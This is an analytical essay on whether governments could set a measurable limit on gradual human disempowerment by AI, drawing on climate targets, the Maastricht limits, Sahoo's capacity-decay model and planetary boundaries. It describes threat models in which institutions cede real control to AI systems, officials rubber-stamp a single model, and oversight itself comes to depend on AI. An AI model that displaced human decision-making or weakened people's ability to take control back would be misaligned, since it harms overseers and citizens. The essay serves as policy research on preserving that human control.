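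Some of the researchers working on these limits recognise the gap. Raman and colleagues include "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms" among intolerable risks, and they criticise limits based on capabilities for leaving out the decline of democratic norms. Jackson and colleagues put the loss of jobs to AI outside the scope of their paper. Altman and Brockman come closest to the subject. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they want people to keep control of the future and warn that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control. But they suggest measuring a model's skill at predicting text, and nobody could work out from that how much influence people still have over the government and the employers in the example.

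## Whether a disempowerment threshold could be defined or would mislead

A government worried about gradual disempowerment could try to limit the loss of human influence itself, instead of the computing power or test scores of individual AI models. It wouldn't have to wait for researchers to find the thresholds that Kulveit and colleagues ask about, because governments agreed on 2°C without knowing of any threshold there. The argument from that precedent has five premises:

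1. A few indicators track the harm well enough to stand for it.
2. Something that governments can control moves those indicators in a stable way, as emissions move temperature.
3. Governments can agree on a limit even where there is no natural boundary.
4. Having the number changes what people do more than it encourages them to game it.
5. People can see a breach in time and undo it.

The argument holds only if all of these conditions are met. If nobody knows what makes the indicator fall, a government can't tell what to cap. And if people discover a breach only after they have lost the power to respond, it is too late for the limit to prevent that loss.

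### Two societies with the same average

Suppose statisticians could measure the share of important decisions that people still make in the economy, culture and the state. In two invented societies, they find:

| | Economy | Culture | State | Average | Product | Areas where people make most decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Society A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Society B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

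The averages are equal. B's product is zero, the worst possible score, because people there make none of the state's decisions. But counting the areas where people make most of the decisions puts B ahead, two to none. Which society looks worse depends on the rule for combining the scores, and no further measurement could show which rule is right. Both societies would meet a treaty requirement of an average of at least 0.4, but only A would meet a requirement of a product of at least 0.1.

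Averaging the scores lets a thriving human economy compensate for a government run by machines. Multiplying them, as Kandasamy's Human Utility Factor does, prevents this only when a score is at or near zero. If people in B made 24% of the government's decisions, B's product would rise to 0.13 and overtake A's, even though machines would still make the other 76%.

Global temperature is an incomplete indicator too, but it works fairly well because most climate harms get worse together. Human influence might behave the same way. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a loss of influence in one area spreads to the others, and that attempts to contain it can backfire. For example, a state that supports people who have lost their jobs to AI repairs some of the economic damage but gains leverage over citizens who now depend on it. If losses always spread like this, the three scores would fall together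 and the rule for combining them would matter little. But losses take time to spread, and a limit is most useful before they do, while the scores still differ.

A single score also cannot easily mark a real threshold, if one exists. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (2025), a review of abrupt changes in nature and society, points out that a tipping point assumes only one variable matters. When several variables matter, the critical value of each depends on the others, so the threshold is a line instead of a point. For example, a largely automated government might be safe while human workers pay 90% of its taxes, but dangerous once AI companies pay most of them. Two countries with the same overall score could therefore be on opposite sides of the line.

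### When counting decisions goes wrong

Suppose a city's residents vote to let an AI system set the budget for four years. They keep the accountants who used to do the work, and they can cancel the arrangement by referendum within a month. A measure of human influence based on the share of budget decisions people make would fall almost to zero, but it would be odd to call these residents disempowered. They have done roughly what voters do when they elect a council, and they could remove the AI system more easily than most voters can remove a council between elections.

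Suppose officials in a ministry sign every decision after reading one AI model's recommendation, and in three years they have never departed from it. On paper, people make 100% of the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues worry about politicians in this position, and Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, expects elected representatives to keep ratifying algorithms' recommendations after real power has moved to the systems that produce them.

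However, perfect agreement doesn't prove that the officials have lost control. A patient may follow a good doctor's advice for thirty years and still refuse an absurd prescription. In September 1983, Soviet satellites and computers reported that five American missiles were on their way. Procedure required the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, to notify the leadership of an attack, but he declared a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. The override rate at Petrov's post was presumably close to zero, but this one override may have prevented a nuclear war.

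The city and the ministry differ in what would happen if people changed their minds or the advice turned bad. A record of past decisions can't show this difference. RAND's model of decisive coalitions comes closer to showing it, because it describes who could get their way. But under the ministry's formal rules, the officials would still appear to be in charge.

The ministry's use of only one model also matters. If every department consults the same one, its biases enter every decision and officials never see a conflicting recommendation. Several independent models would sometimes disagree, and officials would have to work out which was right.

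The first premise is therefore only partly true. Indicators could reveal a broad decline, but near any limit they would misclassify cases like these, which are the ones a limit is supposed to settle.

### Nothing like a tonne of carbon dioxide

A tonne of carbon dioxide causes about the same warming whoever emits it and for whatever purpose, but the effect of AI on human influence depends heavily on how people use it. Suppose two tax offices buy the same system. In one, inspectors decide each case and the system then checks for mistakes. The other office dismisses its inspectors and lets the system decide. Both use the same computing power, but only the second has handed over its decisions. Kulveit and colleagues list the difference between helping people and displacing them as an open research question. Until somebody answers it, a general cap on AI would restrict both offices equally.

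Publishing an index of human influence could also change that influence, whereas reading a thermometer doesn't change the temperature. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. Suppose the index stands at 0.45 and the legal limit is 0.40. Companies might hurry to automate before the limit applies to them, and students might avoid professions they expect AI to take over, which would push the index down faster. Alternatively, alarmed voters might demand restrictions, and the index would rise.

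In the climate case, people react too, by changing what they burn, but physics determines the effect of each tonne of greenhouse gas they emit. In the case of human influence, people can react at every step. The economist Robert Lucas warned in 1976 that statistical relationships that depend on people's reactions tend to change once governments base policies on them.

Central banks have the same difficulty, yet many of them aim for inflation of 2%. Companies and unions that believe in the target help to meet it by setting prices and wages to match, so people's reactions don't make steering impossible. But central banks have decades of monthly price data and an interest rate they can change quickly, and a government trying to steer human influence would have neither. Even with both, central banks in the United States, Britain and the euro area didn't keep inflation from passing 9% in 2022.

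A government could avoid the problem by regulating the indicator directly. A parliament can't set the temperature by law, but it can require a human judge to decide every custody case. The second premise, which otherwise fails, then matters much less. But because the law now applies to the measure itself, it works only if people comply in substance and not just on paper.

### Agreeing on a limit

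*Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) attributes a formal definition of a tipping point to the climate scientist Timothy Lenton and colleagues. They define it as a critical value of some controlling quantity, past which a tiny push causes a significant change in the system within a given time. To apply this definition to disempowerment, someone would have to specify the quantity, the change that counts as significant and the period, which nobody has done convincingly.

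Other fields have this difficulty too. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), which traces these ideas through several disciplines, finds that researchers often use the terms loosely and interchangeably. According to *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems*, thresholds are so hard to observe in real life that some researchers consider the concept useful only in theory.

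The third premise still holds, because a limit can be set without an underlying threshold. A more serious problem is that governments disagree about what they want. Climate negotiators could agree that less warming was better and argue about the cost, because nobody wants a warmer planet for its own sake. But many people want machines to make some decisions, such as which card payments to block as fraud. The best share of decisions for humans to make is probably well below 100%, and there is no reason to expect China, France and the United States to prefer the same figure.

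Governments have nevertheless agreed on limits for things they find useful. The Maastricht Treaty, which European governments signed in 1992, set reference limits of 3% of national output for yearly budget deficits and 60% for public debt. They agreed to these figures even though borrowing pays for schools and railways and no economy starts to work differently when its deficit reaches exactly 3%.

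Human influence might be easier to bargain over than emissions in one respect, because a country that keeps human judges gets most of the benefit itself, whereas the benefit of cutting emissions is shared with the whole world. Each country could choose its own limit, with no global total to divide. The main threat to this arrangement is competition. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries give up the economic gains from AI, the most powerful economies could be those where people have the least influence. The cautious countries would then be under pressure to reduce human influence too.

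### Meeting the number on paper

Greece exceeded the Maastricht limits. In 2009 its government initially forecast a deficit of 3.7% of national output for the year, and the final figure was above 15%. The recession explains part of the gap, but European officials also found that Greek authorities had misreported the data. A limit on the loss of human influence would give governments and companies similar reasons to cheat, and the figures would be much harder to check.

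Suppose a law requires people to make at least 60% of decisions on benefit claims. Out of every 1,000 claims, an agency gives its staff the 600 routine renewals, which they approve with a click, and lets an AI system decide the 400 disputed cases. The agency has complied with the law, but people have lost influence over nearly all the claims where judgement matters.

Kulveit and colleagues expect the temptation to grow with the cost of the rule. If a caseworker costs $40 per claim and the AI system costs $1, the human share adds $23,400 to the cost of every 1,000 claims. An agency that handles a million claims a year could save most of the extra $23.4 million by turning the human step into a formality.

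Sahoo describes a subtler danger, "legitimacy laundering". An institution sets up a public register where people can challenge AI decisions, and auditors appear to review each challenge. The auditors are themselves AI systems and hardly any challenges succeed, but the procedure reassures people, and the institution delegates even more to AI. Sahoo gives no real case of this, though it is plausible because complaints procedures that seldom change anything are common even without AI.

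Supporters of a limit can reply that a number gives courts and voters something definite to enforce. The climate record modestly supports them, since temperature limits seem to have helped governments that were already inclined to act. Lawmakers could also make compliance harder to fake by requiring written reasons from the official, a minimum time for each case, or regular tests of whether the official catches deliberately wrong recommendations. But each of these requirements makes human decisions more expensive, which increases the incentive to get round the rule.

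No government has tried a limit of this kind, so the fourth premise is a guess about how the two effects would balance. A national score would probably do badly, because the institutions being measured would supply most of the data. Narrow rules have better prospects, because an inspector can much more easily check whether a judge heard a case and wrote the judgment than whether people make 60% of a country's decisions.

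### Who would act on a breach

People can respond to a breach only if they still have the skills to take over. Sahoo models how such skills fade:

capacity next year = capacity this year × (1 − δ × delegation − α if the capacity goes unused)

Capacity here means an institution's ability to challenge and change what AI systems recommend. Delegation is the share of decisions made without human deliberation. In the middle case, δ is 8% and α is 9%, so an institution that delegates everything and never practises loses 17% of its capacity each year and has about a tenth left after 12 years.

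Sahoo defines a "reversibility threshold" as the point past which ordinary institutional processes can't restore human capacity, because rebuilding it would cost more than institutions could rationally justify. The date when the simulated institutions reach this threshold depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Yearly loss with full delegation and no practice | Years until the threshold |
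| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 5% | 40–50 |
| Middle | 17% | 15–20 |
| Fast | 30% | 8–12 |

Sahoo concludes that the threshold exists under all settings and that only its date varies. But the equation as printed guarantees this result because it has no term that allows capacity to grow, although real institutions can hire and train people. Without such a term, continued delegation pushes capacity towards zero and past any threshold above zero.

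The historical test, which concerns American budgets and not AI, is also weak. By Sahoo's classification, federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. Sahoo also says this was a fall from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending, which can't be right, because the government spent well over $2 trillion in 2007.

The model is still useful for showing how little anyone knows about the timing. The threshold could be 8 years away or 50, and Sahoo says it shifts with how fast AI improves and how deeply institutions delegate to it.

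Recovery may also require going back further than the point where things went wrong, a property called hysteresis. A court service might close its interpreter school when machines handle 80% of hearings. If it later wants people to handle more than 20% again, reopening the school won't be enough, because the teachers will have retired and the best students will have chosen other careers.

A regulator would also have to enforce the limit, and losing human influence could weaken its ability to do so, whereas warming doesn't stop a climate ministry from measuring temperature. If the regulator used AI to compile the index, draft the yearly report and advise on penalties, officials would learn of a breach only through the systems whose influence they are supposed to judge. Kulveit and colleagues note that human review of AI decisions may depend on more AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control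 to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that people might cede authority in military systems before anyone detects the decline.

Outsiders could do some of the enforcing. The same paper suggests that countries might insist that their rivals keep people in control of their armed forces, because fully autonomous forces would be more dangerous for everyone. Foreign inspectors don't depend on the institutions they inspect, but they need something to measure. Under a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, inspectors used neutron readings to tell banned SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s, which looked the same from outside. But no instrument can show whether an officer is making a decision or just confirming one. The treaty banning biological weapons still has no formal verification system after decades of talks, partly because the same laboratory work can serve peaceful and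 military purposes.

Governments could also arrange the response in advance. A law might let an agency delegate a type of decision to AI for five years, after which the power returns to people unless parliament renews the permission. Nobody would have to detect a breach first. The law would fail if members of parliament followed an AI adviser that always recommended renewal, so it would have to start while they still made up their own minds. The fifth premise is therefore most plausible for a limit set early and cautiously. Climate negotiators could start with 2°C and move towards 1.5°C later, but a government that started with a loose limit on the loss of human influence might not be able to tighten it.

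### A public that fights back

So far, the argument has rested on the assumption that most people do nothing as they lose influence. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks this is unrealistic. He examines the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and a 2025 account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He objects that both Kulveit's group and Kasirzadeh consider only feedback that makes matters worse, treat the public as passive, and expect AI to spread in much the same way everywhere.

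Jedlička has many examples of resistance to draw on. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers have gone on strike over AI, and other opponents have held hunger strikes or tried to sabotage the data used to train AI models. He expects "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the industry, to face a resistance movement of people who have lost jobs or autonomy. The outcome would differ between countries; the European Union, for instance, may absorb the shock better because it protects workers more strongly.

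He calls one possible result a "social singularity", the point at which people's expectations of very advanced AI become powerful enough to redirect its development, perhaps before the technology exists. A forecast of disempowerment could then turn out wrong because people responded to it by preventing the outcome.

The critique is persuasive about the missing feedback. A model in which every reaction makes things worse will end in disaster whatever else it contains, much as Sahoo's equation must end in a loss of capacity. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance will stop working, because states will need people's cooperation less and will use AI to head off protests. The historical cases partly support them. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Hollywood writers had leverage because the studios needed scripts, and workers whom AI can fully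 replace would have much less. Resistance probably works best early, which is also when a limit would work best.

Jedlička also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before sudden unrest interrupts them. He offers no probabilities, and says his framework isn't a complete predictive model.

A smooth trend in a disempowerment index may be a poor guide to the future. The index could also move the wrong way in a crisis. If an uprising replaced an AI-run administration with a general who personally decided everything, the human share of state decisions would jump to 100%, even though nearly everyone in the country had lost influence.

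### Several limits side by side

One alternative is to set separate limits without combining them. The best-known example is the planetary boundaries, which Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed in 2009. They cover nine processes that keep the Earth stable, including the climate, fresh water and the ozone layer. Researchers measure each process with one or two variables, as the Potsdam institute explains in *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025). For carbon dioxide in the air, the boundary is 350 parts per million, which the world passed in the late 1980s.

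The latest assessment, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* (2026), finds that the world has breached seven of the nine boundaries. The exceptions are the ozone layer and aerosols (fine particles in the air). These are also the only two processes to have improved over the past decade, according to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026).

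The same approach would treat the two invented societies more sensibly. If the limit were a human share of at least 0.3 in each area, Society A would meet it everywhere and Society B would fall below it in the state, which shows where the problem is. Nobody would have to decide whether a human economy makes up for an automated government.

In practice, people combine the results anyway. "Seven out of nine" is a single score that gives every boundary the same weight and ignores how far the world has exceeded each one. Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, reports that four of the seven are in the high-risk zone and three are in a zone of increasing risk. The count rose from six in 2024 to seven in 2025 and stayed there in 2026, so it doesn't show that all seven breaches have worsened to their highest recorded levels.

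Critics have also attacked the boundaries themselves. In 2012 the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank, argued that six of the nine processes have no global threshold, so a worldwide boundary for them is arbitrary. In 2018 the ecologists José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm made a similar objection about biodiversity and added that a boundary could encourage people to think damage short of it is safe.

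Defenders can answer the first criticism by treating the boundaries as cautious limits. *Six out of nine planetary boundaries breached, scientists warn*, from IEMA, a professional body for environmental managers, explains that a breach doesn't mean drastic change overnight. This answers the second criticism less well, because if the law required a human share of at least 0.3, an agency at 0.8 might treat the difference as permission to automate.

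Separate limits can still hide local problems. We Don't Have Time notes that the global figure for aerosols can mask unsafe levels in some regions. Similarly, the human share in a country's state as a whole could be healthy while AI systems made every parole decision.

### Limits on speed

Early climate researchers wanted to limit the rate of warming as well as the total. A similar limit on how fast decisions are handed to AI would be attractive because nobody would need to know where a threshold lies. Suppose the harm from handing over a type of decision takes five years to appear. An agency that hands over 4 percentage points of its decisions each year will have handed over 20 points before it sees the first evidence. At 1 point a year, it will have handed over only 5, and most of the people who know how to do the work will still be there.

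Slow changes are hard to measure. If each year's estimate of the human share could be wrong by 3 points in either direction, the difference between two estimates could easily be wrong by about 4. An inspector would need several years of data to tell an agency whose human share was changing by 1 point a year from one whose share was steady.

A speed limit also doesn't prevent a complete loss. At 1 percentage point a year, a human share of 60% would be gone in 60 years. The permitted speed could fall to zero at some minimum share, as the German council's permitted rate of warming did at 2°C, but that would again require a fixed limit. Politics is another obstacle, since the climate speed limits largely disappeared from debate and competing companies and governments would probably find a speed limit on AI at least as inconvenient.

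### Testing whether people can take a decision back

Another alternative is to test directly whether people could take over again. RAND's researchers recommend that organisations check this. An agency could switch off its AI system for a week without warning and have its staff handle the claims. If they can process 2,000 claims in the first year's test and only 1,200 two years later, the agency is becoming less able to do without the system. Hospitals similarly test their backup generators before they need them.

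Such a test handles the hard cases better than a count of decisions. The city that delegated its budget passes if its accountants can still produce one. The ministry whose officials always follow the model has to show that they can decide cases without it and spot bad advice. Between tests, the agency could track some of the warning signs Sahoo suggests, such as how long experts stay in their jobs and how much faster the AI produces recommendations than people can consider them.

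Passing the test requires paying people to keep skills that the agency seldom uses. Sahoo accepts this cost and argues for deliberate inefficiency, including expert-staff budgets that governments can't raid in a crisis. An agency under pressure to save money will be tempted to warn its staff beforehand or schedule the test for a quiet week, so outsiders would have to choose the date.

Testing agencies one at a time could also mislead. Twenty agencies might each pass by calling on the same 500 retired specialists, who couldn't help all twenty at once. A government would have to test several agencies together from time to time, which would be disruptive. Some systems, such as those that balance an electricity grid, may be too dangerous to switch off for a test. Some decisions, such as launching a missile, can't be taken back, so people have to be in control before such decisions are made, as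 Petrov was.

A test of skill also can't show whether people would want to take over, or whether those in power would let them. A country could keep thousands of trained officials on standby and never use them, because voters had come to trust the AI completely or because the government ignored a vote to use them. Elections and courts would have to settle both questions, and no drill can fully test those institutions.

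Somebody would still have to choose the pass mark, as with any other limit. But an agency that failed the test would know it had to hire and train enough people to pass the next one, whereas a government that learned its national index had fallen from 0.41 to 0.39 would first have to find out why.
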